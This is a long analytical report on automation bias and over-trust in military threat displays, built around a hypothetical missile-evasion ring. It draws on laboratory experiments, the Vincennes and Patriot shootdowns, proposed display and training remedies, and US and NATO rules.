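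In a 2004 paper on automation bias, Mary Cummings, a researcher and former US Navy fighter pilot, described an experiment in which participants had to redirect Tomahawk missiles in flight to new targets. Computer recommendations helped them decide faster, but when a recommendation was wrong, they tended to accept it and made worse decisions than participants whose display left more of the choice to them. This matches the laboratory findings on recommendations and status displays.

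In 2005, Mark St. John, Harvey Smallman and colleagues published a test of a naval air defence display with 27 experienced US Navy personnel. Software continuously rated the threat from each aircraft and dimmed the symbols of those it rated less threatening. The participants responded to threats about 25 per cent faster than with an ordinary display. They spot-checked the dimmed aircraft rather than simply accepting the software's ratings, and the dimming had very little effect on which aircraft they considered a serious threat.

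This is perhaps the most encouraging result for the ring's designers, because the aid, much like the ring, changed the appearance of symbols to show a judgement about danger. But the participants could still inspect the dimmed aircraft on the screen and knew what to look for, whereas the ring's operator cannot inspect the missile behind a green segment in the same way.

### Why the results point both ways

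The experiments produced conflicting results partly because they measured different things. Kahn and colleagues counted answers that people changed after receiving advice. *Black Box Warfare* compared approval of human and AI advice, and the Australian simulation compared decisions made with and without labels. Someone could do well on all three measures simply by being stubborn, but might do badly in a test where the aid was usually right and following it was the best policy.

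The rate of wrong advice is especially important. About half of the advice in the West Point study was wrong, as were about half of the Australian labels. People have little reason to become complacent about an aid that fails this often, particularly if they can see its errors. If the ring were right 95 per cent of the time, its operators might behave more like Skitka's students than like these cadets.

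The experiments also differed in how people could check the advice. In the easier West Point rounds, they could compare the aircraft with a guide, and in the Australian clips they could see the object in the person's hands. An operator with a missile 40 kilometres away has no comparable visual check. The Australian trainees' own accounts suggest that this matters. With correct labels, 29 per cent said the label had helped their decision when the footage was clear, and 38 per cent when it was blurred, although their actual decisions showed no significant effect.

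Time pressure may also explain some of the differences. Some Australian trainees felt no urgency during the 20-second clips, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues think they might have relied on the labels more if they had felt rushed. The West Point cadets had less time to identify the aircraft and still followed few wrong recommendations, so a short deadline does not always cause over-reliance. But they identified one aircraft at a time and had no other tasks.

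The advice also differed in format: the cadets read a sentence, the trainees saw a text label, and the Navy personnel saw symbols get dimmer. None of these tests compared the same wrong advice in words and in colour.

### From attacking a target to evading a missile

The Israeli participants' aversion may say more about decisions to attack than about AI. Suppose that a correct strike has a benefit b and a mistaken one does harm h, while rejecting the strike has no effect. If p is the chance that the recommendation is right, approving it is worthwhile when

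p × b > (1 − p) × h

which is the same as

p > h / (b + h)

If the harm of a mistake equals the benefit of a correct strike, the recommendation has to be more than 50 per cent likely to be right. If the harm is nine times as great, because many civilians would die, it has to be more than 90 per cent likely.

Suppose a participant thinks that an intelligence officer is right 92 per cent of the time and the AI 85 per cent. They should approve both recommendations when the harm is low, but only the officer's when it is high. The gap in approval between human and AI advice then appears at high collateral damage, as it did in the Israeli experiments, even though the participant trusts the AI equally at both levels of harm. More detailed information could close the gap by making the participant more than 90 per cent sure of both the officer's recommendation and the AI's.

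Rejecting a strike usually means doing nothing, but an operator using the ring has to choose a heading for an aircraft under attack, and staying on course may be the worst option. Following the ring makes sense if it is more likely to be right than the operator alone, which could easily be true of a ring that is right 85 per cent of the time. The same participant could therefore reject an AI's advice to strike but follow its advice to turn, while trusting both equally.

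A commander who doubts a targeting recommendation can often ask for more information, but a missile keeps approaching while the operator thinks, and some turns that were survivable at first no longer are. This makes checking the display riskier and following it more attractive.

Blame may also affect whether operators follow AI advice. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that people judge harmful inaction less severely than harmful action, which gives someone a reason to reject a doubtful strike. An operator under missile attack cannot avoid blame in the same way by doing nothing. Dobos and colleagues describe how people can also feel less responsible by deferring to a machine. An operator who lost the aircraft after turning towards green could point to the display's recommendation, but would find the loss much harder to explain after turning towards red.

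A pilot on board would also be following the ring to survive, and fear could make a green segment very hard to resist. The operator of an unmanned F-16 risks only the aircraft and the mission, and so would feel less pressure to follow it. The best available evidence on protective advice comes from NASA's test of last-resort guidance, which found 98 per cent compliance, but none of that guidance was deliberately wrong.

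The findings on aversion to strikes therefore apply poorly to missile evasion. The finding that the Australian trainees lost trust after a visible mistake probably applies better, but only to mistakes the operator notices.

### Cadets, surveys and crews under fire

One objection to these experiments is that most participants were not crews in combat. A cadet who misidentifies an aircraft in an online survey loses nothing and has no alarms, radio calls or tired colleagues to deal with.

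Horowitz and Kahn defended testing members of the public by arguing that fairly junior personnel would do this kind of identification, and that there was no reason to expect them to differ from other people. The West Point study weakens that defence, because if cadets follow wrong advice about half as often as similar members of the public, the public is not a safe substitute for the military.

Kahn and colleagues have a better case for using cadets, who have military training and will become army officers. They also argue that the three-year gap between the two surveys does not matter much, because identifying the aircraft requires no knowledge of AI and most people's understanding of AI is still limited. This is plausible for the task, but less so for trust in AI, since chatbots became widely used between 2022 and 2025. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with more senior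 officers, enlisted leaders and other branches of the military. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

Shereshevsky calls *Black Box Warfare* a single study with clear limitations. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use longer, more complicated scenarios with higher stakes, and an AI that is right about 80 per cent of the time. More than half of the trainees in their study found the clips mostly or completely realistic, but some said that a real enemy would have been less obvious.

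These replies address who took part better than they address the conditions participants worked in. Having experienced officers answer the same survey at a desk would not show how they behave under attack. A simulator could add workload and time pressure, but it could not make participants believe that a missile was coming.

Crews also work under orders, and Kahn and colleagues point out that procedures could require personnel to trust an AI system more than its accuracy justifies. A sceptical operator might then follow a wrong green segment because squadron rules required it, and a survey of individual attitudes would not predict this. The researchers suggest studying the problem with teams in a laboratory.

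## Threat displays in the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns

The crew of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* believed they were under attack when they shot down an Iranian airliner on 3 July 1988. American Patriot crews believed they were facing missiles when they shot down two friendly aircraft during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Official investigators later compared what the displays showed with what the crews did.

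Neither system used machine learning or predicted the outcomes of manoeuvres. But the crews, like the ring's operator, had very little time to judge a danger they could not see.

### The airliner that was climbing

The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport shared by civil and military aircraft. The crew mistook it for an F-14 fighter. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from the ship hit the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

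The ship's Aegis system, which combined radar, computers and displays, recorded the flight on tape. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), the airliner climbed steadily until the missiles hit it, but several crew members remembered it descending.

| Distance from the ship (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Altitude that crew members recalled (feet) |
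|---|---|---|
| 25 | 8,400 | 12,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000 or 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 or 7,800 |

The same operator recalled altitudes of 12,000 feet at 25 miles and 7,800 feet at 10 miles, which imply a steep descent that never happened. The investigators noted that the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell, 33 seconds after the missiles hit. Some memories of a low altitude may therefore come from after the launch, but that cannot explain the reports of a descent that the captain heard before it.

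The large screens in front of the captain and his advisers showed each aircraft's position, course and speed, but not its altitude. An operator had to select the aircraft and read its altitude on a small console display. The number was correct, but nothing beside it showed whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, so the operator had to remember an earlier reading and compare the two.

*Machine Failing* (2024), a study of software in military accidents, reports that in the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at Aegis's builder, RCA, argued for an indicator of altitude change. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier versions of such systems. The display lacked this indicator in 1988.

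The large screens could also show short labels typed by the crew, and an operator had labelled the airliner "F-14". Everyone could see this wrong identification, while the evidence against it was on the small displays.

The label came from a misleading reading. Military and civil aircraft carry transponders that answer a radio query with a code, a system called identification friend or foe (IFF). One operator received a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. But the range setting on the operator's equipment did not follow the selected aircraft automatically, so the equipment stayed pointed at the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew away. The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The main Aegis record held only the airliner's civilian code.

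### How expectation filled the gap

The crew had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had recently moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of trouble over the holiday weekend, and the approaching aircraft did not answer radio warnings. A Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist who advised the investigators suggested *scenario fulfilment* as an explanation, in which people unconsciously distort evidence to fit what they already believe. The officer's assistant who tracked the air picture, convinced that the aircraft was an F-14, kept reporting over the internal circuit that its altitude was falling, and eventually began yelling.

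The captain's air-warfare adviser passed these reports on without looking at the altitude display directly in front of him, and testified that he "had no reason to doubt them."

There are simpler explanations for the false reports. In the last minute, the aircraft's distance from the ship fell from about 15 nautical miles to 10 while its altitude rose from about 11,000 feet to 13,000. Someone who heard "fifteen, twelve, ten" without a unit could easily have taken the numbers for altitudes in thousands of feet. The investigators considered this possible. They also considered it possible that someone had misread the console.

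*Machine Failing* also discusses the possibility that the crew read another aircraft's data. Aegis first tracked the airliner as number 4474, then changed this to 4131, the number used by a nearby American ship. The old number passed to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier, so anyone who asked for 4474 would have got the details of a descending aircraft. The tapes show that one operator did select 4474 for five seconds. The Navy aircraft's speed was 448 knots, close to the 445 that the *Vincennes* later reported for the airliner, which was really flying at about 380, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

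The senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely that altitude alone had determined the decision to fire. General George Crist, head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent "may have been pivotal". The investigators concluded that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the Aegis data.

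### The Tornado that looked like a missile

A Patriot battery uses radar to find incoming threats and fires missiles to intercept them. In Iraq, its main job was to stop ballistic missiles, but it could also defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado jet descending towards its base in Kuwait appeared on one crew's screen as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

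The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. The Patriot computer classified objects by their flight path and other features, including whether they responded to an IFF query. The inquiry found that the computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles, which covered missiles from all over the world, were far too broad for the known threat from Iraq.

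The crew had few ways to check the symbol:

- **Query the aircraft.** They did, but the Tornado did not answer. Its transponder had probably lost power, a fault that the cockpit might not have shown. The battery had no codes loaded for a second, unencrypted type of query.
- **Ask headquarters.** The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture.
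- **Wait.** The computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the crew had learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on spotting false alarms.

The computer had already used the missing reply to classify the aircraft, so it gave the crew no independent reason to believe the symbol, though it may have looked like confirmation.

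US Central Command concluded that the Patriot crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that Central Command officials attributed the misidentification to the jet's failed transponder. The British inquiry listed the transponder failure as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training or operation.

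### A missile that did not exist

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), a US Army Research Laboratory psychologist who has worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how a precaution taken after the loss of the Tornado contributed to another such accident. Patriot units switched their launchers to standby but left the control system in automatic mode, intending to give people a second look before anything fired.

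Less than two weeks later, electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile where there was none. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, a launcher fired at once. The interceptor picked up a US Navy F/A-18 with its own seeker and destroyed the aircraft, killing the pilot.

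The display was wrong, but over-trust only partly explains what happened. The officer wanted to get ready and did not realise, or had forgotten, that the order would start an attack. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers the recommendation unfair and an example of hindsight bias.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, examined both shootdowns and a third incident, in which an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one. It found that the encrypted IFF system had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and that air defence units shared too little information. It also criticised Patriot's largely automatic operation, which would suit a heavy missile attack but not the war in Iraq, where there were nine ballistic missile engagements and some 41,000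 flights by friendly aircraft.

With so many friendly flights, even a very low error rate matters. Suppose the software mistook one flight in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false missiles alongside the nine real ones, and the share of missile symbols that were correct would be

9 / (9 + 41,000 × 0.0001) = 69 per cent

The actual record was better than this invented example. Hawley counts eleven engagements of supposed missiles, two of which hit friendly aircraft, so about 82 per cent were against real missiles. But the nine real ones were all ballistic missiles, so intercepting them did not show that crews could trust the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, which led a crew to shoot down the Tornado.

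### Opposite errors

The *Vincennes* crew misread or overlooked a correct altitude, while the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed an incorrect symbol. Telling crews to trust their displays less might have saved the Tornado, but it would have been bad advice on the *Vincennes*, where the display was more accurate than what colleagues were saying.

The same advice could harm an operator using the coloured ring. Suppose the ring correctly shows south as green, but a colleague shouts that a missile is coming from there. An operator who has learned to doubt the ring might turn north, into a red segment.

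The *Vincennes* crew also trusted a machine reading, the stray military code, so the contrast is not perfect. Both crews also had evidence that seemed to agree but was not independent. Four people on the *Vincennes* thought the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that they might not have reached that conclusion separately. The Patriot crew had a missile symbol and a missing IFF reply, but the missing reply had helped to produce the symbol. A map of estimated launch positions is a similarly weak check on the ring.

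### What an accident can prove

These cases show that trained crews who believe they are in danger can act on a false symbol or miss a correct number, but not how often this happens. Investigators examined the shootdowns closely because people died, but nobody held a comparable inquiry into each time a crew was right to trust a display. At least eight of the nine ballistic missile interceptions succeeded, and they also depended on crews letting the automation act quickly.

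A single accident also cannot show how much over-trust contributed compared with other causes. The Tornado might have survived with a working transponder, narrower criteria, better communications or a different route. The Patriot crew were following their rules and training, so the outcome does not show how much they personally trusted the symbol. *Machine Failing* places much of the blame on earlier decisions, because the developers of both systems got user feedback too late to change the basic design.

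Investigators could not recover what the *Vincennes*'s captain and two of the senior officers had selected on their consoles, so they had to rely on testimony for what the three officers looked at. The recalled altitudes show how unreliable such testimony can be.

Applying the cases to the ring requires further caution because its neural networks contain no list of classification criteria. People wrote Patriot's criteria, so the British inquiry could examine them and conclude that they were too broad. To find a similar fault in the ring, an investigator would have to test its networks on many simulated attacks.

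### What changed afterwards

The *Vincennes* investigators recommended an option to show altitude on the large screens and a way to make the IFF query follow the selected aircraft. Crowe also asked the Navy to consider displaying the words "ascending" or "descending". The Secretary of Defense approved the report, but the Navy may not have made these changes. Crist had sent the air-warfare adviser a letter of censure for failing to check the altitude, but the Secretary had the letter withdrawn.

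After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force first responded to the Patriot shootdowns by barring Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley points out that a ballistic missile often arrives before crews can get permission, so the restriction effectively removed Patriot from the war. No more ballistic missiles came, so nobody found out what harm the restriction might have done.

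The Army later accepted that the system could be wrong, added oversight to decisions to fire and taught trainees to question the system's classifications. But as of 2017, according to Hawley, training was not much longer, and crews still made similar errors in tests when events departed from the script. In Britain, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of transponder failure. The Ministry of Defence said in 2004 that it was implementing the inquiry's recommendations.

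In December 2024, the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship had misidentified the jet as an anti-ship cruise missile fired by Yemen's Houthi rebels. Task & Purpose reports that the Navy's investigation found the captain's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent", whereas the 1988 investigators had judged that the *Vincennes*'s captain acted prudently on the information he had.

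## Display designs and training meant to prevent over-trust

After the *Vincennes* and Patriot shootdowns, investigators and commanders tried to fix both the displays and the crews' training. The designers of the coloured ring can also change the display or the training, and either change should make operators doubt the ring more when it is wrong than when it is right.

Suppose that 95 of the ring's next 100 forecasts are right, and that operators follow 98 per cent of the right ones and 80 per cent of the wrong ones. The table compares two hypothetical remedies. A general warning makes operators 10 percentage points less likely to follow any forecast. A more selective display cuts the share of wrong forecasts they follow from 80 to 40 per cent, and the share of right ones from 98 to 96 per cent.

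| | Wrong forecasts followed | Right forecasts rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original ring | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| General warning | 3.5 | 11.4 |
| Selective display | 2.0 | 3.8 |

The general warning makes operators reject 19 more good forecasts for every bad one it stops them from following, while the selective display makes them reject about one more.

Measures meant to improve reliance on AI have a mixed record. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and counted seven in which such a measure had a positive effect, five a negative effect and six no clear effect.

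### Showing that a prediction is uncertain

The simplest change is to colour each segment by the cautious 90 per cent figure instead of the average, which gives the operator a safety margin without adding symbols or a probability to interpret. But the ring will then show fewer ways out, and operators who see many orange segments turn out to be harmless may start to ignore orange. No published experiment appears to have tested this trade-off with operators.

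A warning colour also doesn't show the reason for the warning. A segment could be orange because the missile will probably pass close by, or because the launch data are poor. Waiting a few seconds might make sense if better data are on the way, but not if the missile is going to pass close by.

A display could fade or hatch a segment to show that the data behind it are poor, separately from how much danger it indicates. In 2002 Richard Finger and Ann Bisantz tested icons that looked more degraded as the identity of a radar contact became less certain. People could easily put these icons in the right order. In a second experiment, participants judged whether contacts were friendly or hostile. One group saw only degraded icons, another saw degraded icons with printed probabilities, and a third saw ordinary icons with printed probabilities. The group with only degraded icons did at least as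 well as the others, and better on some measures.

Hatching is probably a safer way than fading to show uncertainty on the ring. A faded red segment attracts less attention, and operators could mistake it for a mild danger when it means a serious danger that the software predicts with low confidence.

*Analyzing the Impact of Improved Situational Awareness on Command and Control System* (2025) gives some support for printed numbers. It tested map displays of targets identified by AI. One design printed the probability of each identification as a label, and another showed a dot that users had to hover over for details. Situation awareness was best with the labels, which ensured that users read all the relevant probabilities. The sample was small, and the study compared only these two ways of showing uncertainty. It compared visible numbers with hidden ones, not numbers with pictures, so it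 does not contradict Finger and Bisantz. With the ring, too, operators should not have to do anything to see a warning about uncertainty.

Gardony et al. describe two further options. One is to state a chance as a frequency, such as 1 in 10, which people tend to understand better than a percentage, especially if they are not good with numbers. The other is a hypothetical outcome plot, an animation that shows one possible outcome per frame. The ring's software already generates many possible versions of a launch, so it could show them in turn, and a segment with a 10 per cent chance of a hit would be red in about one frame in ten.

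The animation takes time to read, however. At five frames a second, an operator who watched that segment for two seconds would have a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing no red. The operator could also mistake the changing colours for changes in the threat.

All these methods show only the uncertainty that the software can estimate. For launches unlike those in its training data, it may have no sound estimate, and a separate "no estimate" state would be less misleading than a colour. A grey segment with a cross through it would avoid the problem with NASA's bands, where an uncoloured heading could be either safe or unchecked. But operators would lose the aid in unfamiliar situations, so they need a procedure for when the ring turns grey. Designers would also have to ensure that it rarely turns grey when the estimate is sound. Published work on abstaining models mostly tests whether the model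 abstains at the right time, not how a person under attack responds when it does.

### Showing how reliable the aid is now

An operator who knows that the ring is right 95 per cent of the time still does not know whether to believe it now. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested one remedy, a display of an aid's current confidence and how that had changed over time. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator, with an aid that used a neural network to detect ice on the aircraft and advise on how to handle it. Half of the pilots had the display, and the other half knew only the aid's overall reliability.

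The pilots with the updated display had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work. This is the best evidence for any of the display changes, because it comes from experienced pilots who had to act on a neural network's advice in flight.

Part of the benefit may not carry over to the ring. A pilot who responds wrongly to ice can feel the aircraft getting worse and try something else, but an operator who turns the wrong way may get no sign of the mistake until the missile arrives.

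The display also depends on the aid having low confidence when it is likely to be wrong. Against a new type of missile, the ring could be wrong despite a high confidence score, and showing that score would probably make over-trust worse.

Some of the reliability information would therefore have to come from outside the networks. Suppose the ring is right 95 per cent of the time against the familiar missile and 60 per cent against a new one, and intelligence officers think that 30 per cent of the missiles in the area are new. The ring's expected reliability is then

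0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.60 = 84.5 per cent

If the share of new missiles rises to 80 per cent, the figure falls to 67. Ground staff could enter a new estimate before each mission. This estimate would be rough, but it would account for an error that the networks cannot detect.

Where the display shows reliability also matters. In 2011 Heather Neyedli, Justin Hollands and Greg Jamieson tested displays for a combat identification system, which helps soldiers tell friends from enemies. Each display showed a target's identity and the system's reliability, either in one graphic or in two. People relied on the system more appropriately when one graphic showed both. They also distinguished targets better when a random mesh showed the reliability than when a pie chart did, although in a follow-up with still images this advantage appeared only at lower levels of reliability. The ring's designers should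 therefore mark reliability on the segments instead of on a gauge in the corner.

People can calibrate their trust in an automated system better without spending more time monitoring it. In 2013, Tove Helldin, a Swedish researcher, and three colleagues ran a driving simulator study with 59 people. Drivers who could see how well an automated car was performing trusted it less and spent more time looking away from the road, but took over faster when they had to. An operator with a mission to run would benefit from the same combination.

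### Explaining a colour

In *Situational Adapting System supporting Team Situation Awareness*, Helldin, Erlandsson and colleagues interviewed two Swedish fighter pilots with between 650 and 1,500 flight hours. The pilots wanted a quality rating on data shared within the team. They judged a threat by its position, its type, how long it had been able to reach them and how reliable the information about it was. They doubted that a system could evaluate threats well, because it would not know where the pilot intended to fly.

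The ring shows none of those four factors, but it could easily show which missile determines a segment's colour, because the software already identifies that missile when it picks the smallest distance. Naming the missile would explain the colour exactly, whereas an explanation of how a network arrived at 2.3 kilometres would be approximate at best.

Naming the missile behind each colour would let operators check the colour against other reports. If missile C makes the western segment red and a radar aircraft reports that C has fallen into the sea, the operator knows that the red is out of date. Naming the nearest missile would help less with a false green, because the name does not show that the missile's predicted distance is wrong. The display should therefore also state the type of missile that the software has assumed, so that an operator who has read a warning about a new missile can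 compare the warning with that assumption.

Two research programmes offer broader versions of this idea. *Option awareness*, a term from Mark Pfaff and colleagues, means understanding how good the available options are and which factors and tipping points make them so. In their emergency-response studies, participants made decisions such as how many fire engines to send to an incident. Those who saw the likely results of each option were more likely to find the one that held up best under uncertainty, and they decided faster and more confidently. The extra confidence would be a drawback if the predictions were wrong.

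In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed a three-level model of transparency. The levels are what a machine is doing or proposing, why, and what it expects to happen, including how uncertain it is. The ring is unusual because it shows the expected result without the reasons. In a 2016 experiment from the same laboratory, people managing several unmanned vehicles made better decisions about an agent's plans when they could see all three levels, and they took no longer to respond and reported no greater workload.

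In 2014, Helldin and colleagues gave fighter pilots an aid for classifying objects from sensor data. The pilots classified objects most accurately, and trusted the aid most, when it showed the sensor values behind its suggestion. But they took longer to decide than without the aid, and reported a slightly higher workload.

More trust is not always better. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) tested AI explanations with people who were judging the tone of reviews and answering questions from a law school entrance test. The explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information closed the gap between soldiers' acceptance of human and AI advice, but this does not show that the soldiers got better at spotting bad advice.

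An explanation can fail to prevent over-trust because it gives operators a reason to agree with the software. "South is green because all three missiles are far behind you" sounds convincing even if the software has assumed the wrong type of missile. "South is green if these are type X missiles" is less reassuring, but the operator can see which assumption to question. Designers should therefore prefer stating assumptions to giving arguments, although nobody appears to have compared the two on such a display.

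### Deciding before seeing the advice

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021) called such designs *cognitive forcing functions* and tested them with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose ways to reduce the carbohydrates, with advice from a simulated AI. Some had to decide before the advice appeared, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it.

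The forcing designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing only the advice and an explanation. But participants tended to dislike the designs that worked best, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more.

Committing to an answer before seeing the AI's advice can also make people stubborn. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) had veterinary radiologists read X-rays with AI advice. Those who recorded a provisional answer first were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. The general warning in the opening table has a similar effect, leading people to reject many good forecasts along with the bad ones.

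Lack of time is the bigger obstacle for the ring. In the four-missile scenario, the F-16 was hit 34 seconds after launch, so a half-minute pause for reflection would have left about four seconds. Pilots interviewed by Helldin and colleagues said they could have a couple of minutes or only a few seconds between detecting a threat and being at risk from it. A long-range launch might give the operator time to name a direction first, but the operator may not know whether a launch is long-range until the software has assessed it.

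Judgement-first designs are more practical in training. An instructor could freeze an exercise at launch, have the operator choose a heading, and only then reveal the ring. In a related 2025 study of 628 people, Buçinca and colleagues gave some participants explanations that contrasted the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. These participants became better at deciding on their own than those who received ordinary explanations, without losing accuracy while they had the aid. After an exercise, the ring's software could give the same kind of explanation, for example why south was a better heading than west, which most operators would choose.

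### Training with a ring that fails

Instructors have to plant errors in training exercises, because an operator may never see the ring fail in ordinary practice. If the ring is wrong once in 20 engagements, the chance that an operator will see no errors in 12 practice engagements is 0.95¹², or 54 per cent.

In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether experiencing an automated aid's failures during training reduces over-trust. Twenty-four people ran a simulated process plant with an aid for diagnosing faults. Some had experienced failures of the aid during training, while the others had only been told that it could fail. Those who had experienced failures checked more of the relevant information before accepting a diagnosis. With so few participants, the study was better able to detect this change than any reduction in how often people followed wrong diagnoses.

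Skitka, Mosier and two colleagues reported in 2000 that training people about automation bias reduced commission errors (following wrong automated advice) but not omission errors (missing problems the automation did not flag), for both individuals and two-person crews. An operator with this training might question a green segment more readily but still miss a launch that the sensors did not detect. Designers would need another remedy for omissions, such as a sound when a radio report mentions a threat that the ring does not show.

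If instructors scatter planted failures at random, operators can learn only that the ring is sometimes wrong, and may come to doubt it everywhere. Many of the Australian trainee officers stopped trusting their labels after the first mistake they noticed. Instructors should instead tie failures to conditions operators can recognise, such as a report of a new missile, a launch from beyond 80 kilometres or a return to a heading after flying the opposite way. They should also include many engagements in which the ring is right and following it saves the aircraft.

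Debriefing after a simulated failure matters as much as the failure itself. A simulator can show the true miss distance beside the predicted one and replay the directions the operator rejected, which is not possible in combat.

This training takes simulator time and instructors, which may be hard to get. Hawley says the Army did not lengthen its crews' training much even after the Patriot shootdowns.

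### Redesigning the three-missile ring

The table applies these measures to the southern segment in the three-missile case. It uses the same invented figures as before: an average predicted miss of 2.3 kilometres, a 90 per cent chance that the miss will exceed 1.7 kilometres, and missile C as the nearest.

| Change | What the operator sees | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Colour by the cautious figure | Orange instead of green, if green starts at 2 km | No test with operators |
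| Print that figure in the segment | "1.7" | Indirect: a small study of command displays |
| Hatch the segment when launch data are poor | No hatching, since the data are good | Indirect: degraded icons for identifying contacts |
| Mark the ring's current reliability | A medium mark, because some missiles here may be new | Good: icing and combat identification experiments |
| Name the nearest missile and its assumed type | "C, type X" | Mixed: explanations can also increase reliance on wrong advice |
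| Grey out segments with no sound estimate | Not grey, since every launch is in range | No test with operators |

The first change would leave the ring with no green segment. That would be misleading if the designers had already set the threshold at 2 kilometres to allow for error, because they would be counting the same margin twice. If they used a cautious figure, they could start green at 1.5 kilometres, and south would be green again.

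Showing a colour, a number, a reliability mark and a missile type on each of eight segments would put 32 pieces of information around the aircraft. The pilots in the Swedish interviews wanted less on their screens. A reasonable compromise is to colour all eight segments but show the other details, without hovering or clicking, only for the present heading and the direction with the largest cautious figure. An operator considering a third direction for the sake of the mission would have to select it to see its details, which would take time.

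If designers can make only one change to the display, adding the current reliability mark has the strongest support. The mark should reflect what intelligence officers know about the missiles, or it will be most reassuring when the ring is least prepared. Operators also need failure training to learn how to respond to a medium mark.

### What official rules require

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the main American policy, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires a weapon's interface to be "readily understandable to trained operators" so that they can make informed decisions about using it. The directive also requires training and procedures that help operators and commanders understand what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. These requirements apply well to the ring, but they do not set a limit on over-trust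 or require anyone to measure it.

The directive probably does not apply to the ring, which neither selects targets nor fires at them. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an entry in a database of AI policies, dates the directive to January 2023 and describes its subject as autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems. An American air force could adopt the ring without the directive's reviews, but other rules on testing and equipment design would still apply.

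The directive's 2023 wording may also not last. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that. In a letter to the defence secretary, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, warned about an update that shortens testing or limits operators' ability to use their judgement. He also asked how the new version would deal with the risks of targeting recommendations from decision-support systems.

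A revised directive could cover more software if it defined weapons more broadly. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues for treating the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system in its own right. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours a more modest update. Even the broader definition might not cover an aid that only helps an aircraft escape.

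A Senate committee has proposed more specific rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June as part of the annual defence bill. The draft would require systems to give their controllers adequate monitoring data, and would have the Pentagon's test office check that the systems work in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt. It would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This record could help reveal over-trust if it included cases in which an operator followed bad advice and survived.

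NATO's guidance covers more systems but in less detail. In 2021 the alliance adopted six principles for the responsible use of AI in defence, which call for AI applications to be suitably understandable and traceable, and to be tested within well-defined uses. Sweden, where Saab is developing the ring, joined NATO in 2024. The testing principle would be a good reason to state which missiles and launch distances the ring covers. But operators can still trust an easily understood display too much, and the ring, with its simple colours, may be an example.

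### The missing experiment

An experiment on over-trust in the ring would need trained operators, a simulator and some segments that are wrongly green. Researchers would randomly assign the operators to use the ring, see the same eight predicted distances as numbers, or see only the map of launches. All three groups would face the same attacks and have the same radio reports and intelligence notes.

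The predictions would be right in most engagements, but in a few the missile would perform better than the software assumed, and a dangerous direction would appear green on the ring or as 2.3 kilometres in the list. In those cases, an intelligence note about the new missile would be available, giving a careful operator a fair chance of noticing the problem. The group without predictions would be the baseline, and comparing results from the ring and the list would show the effect of colour.

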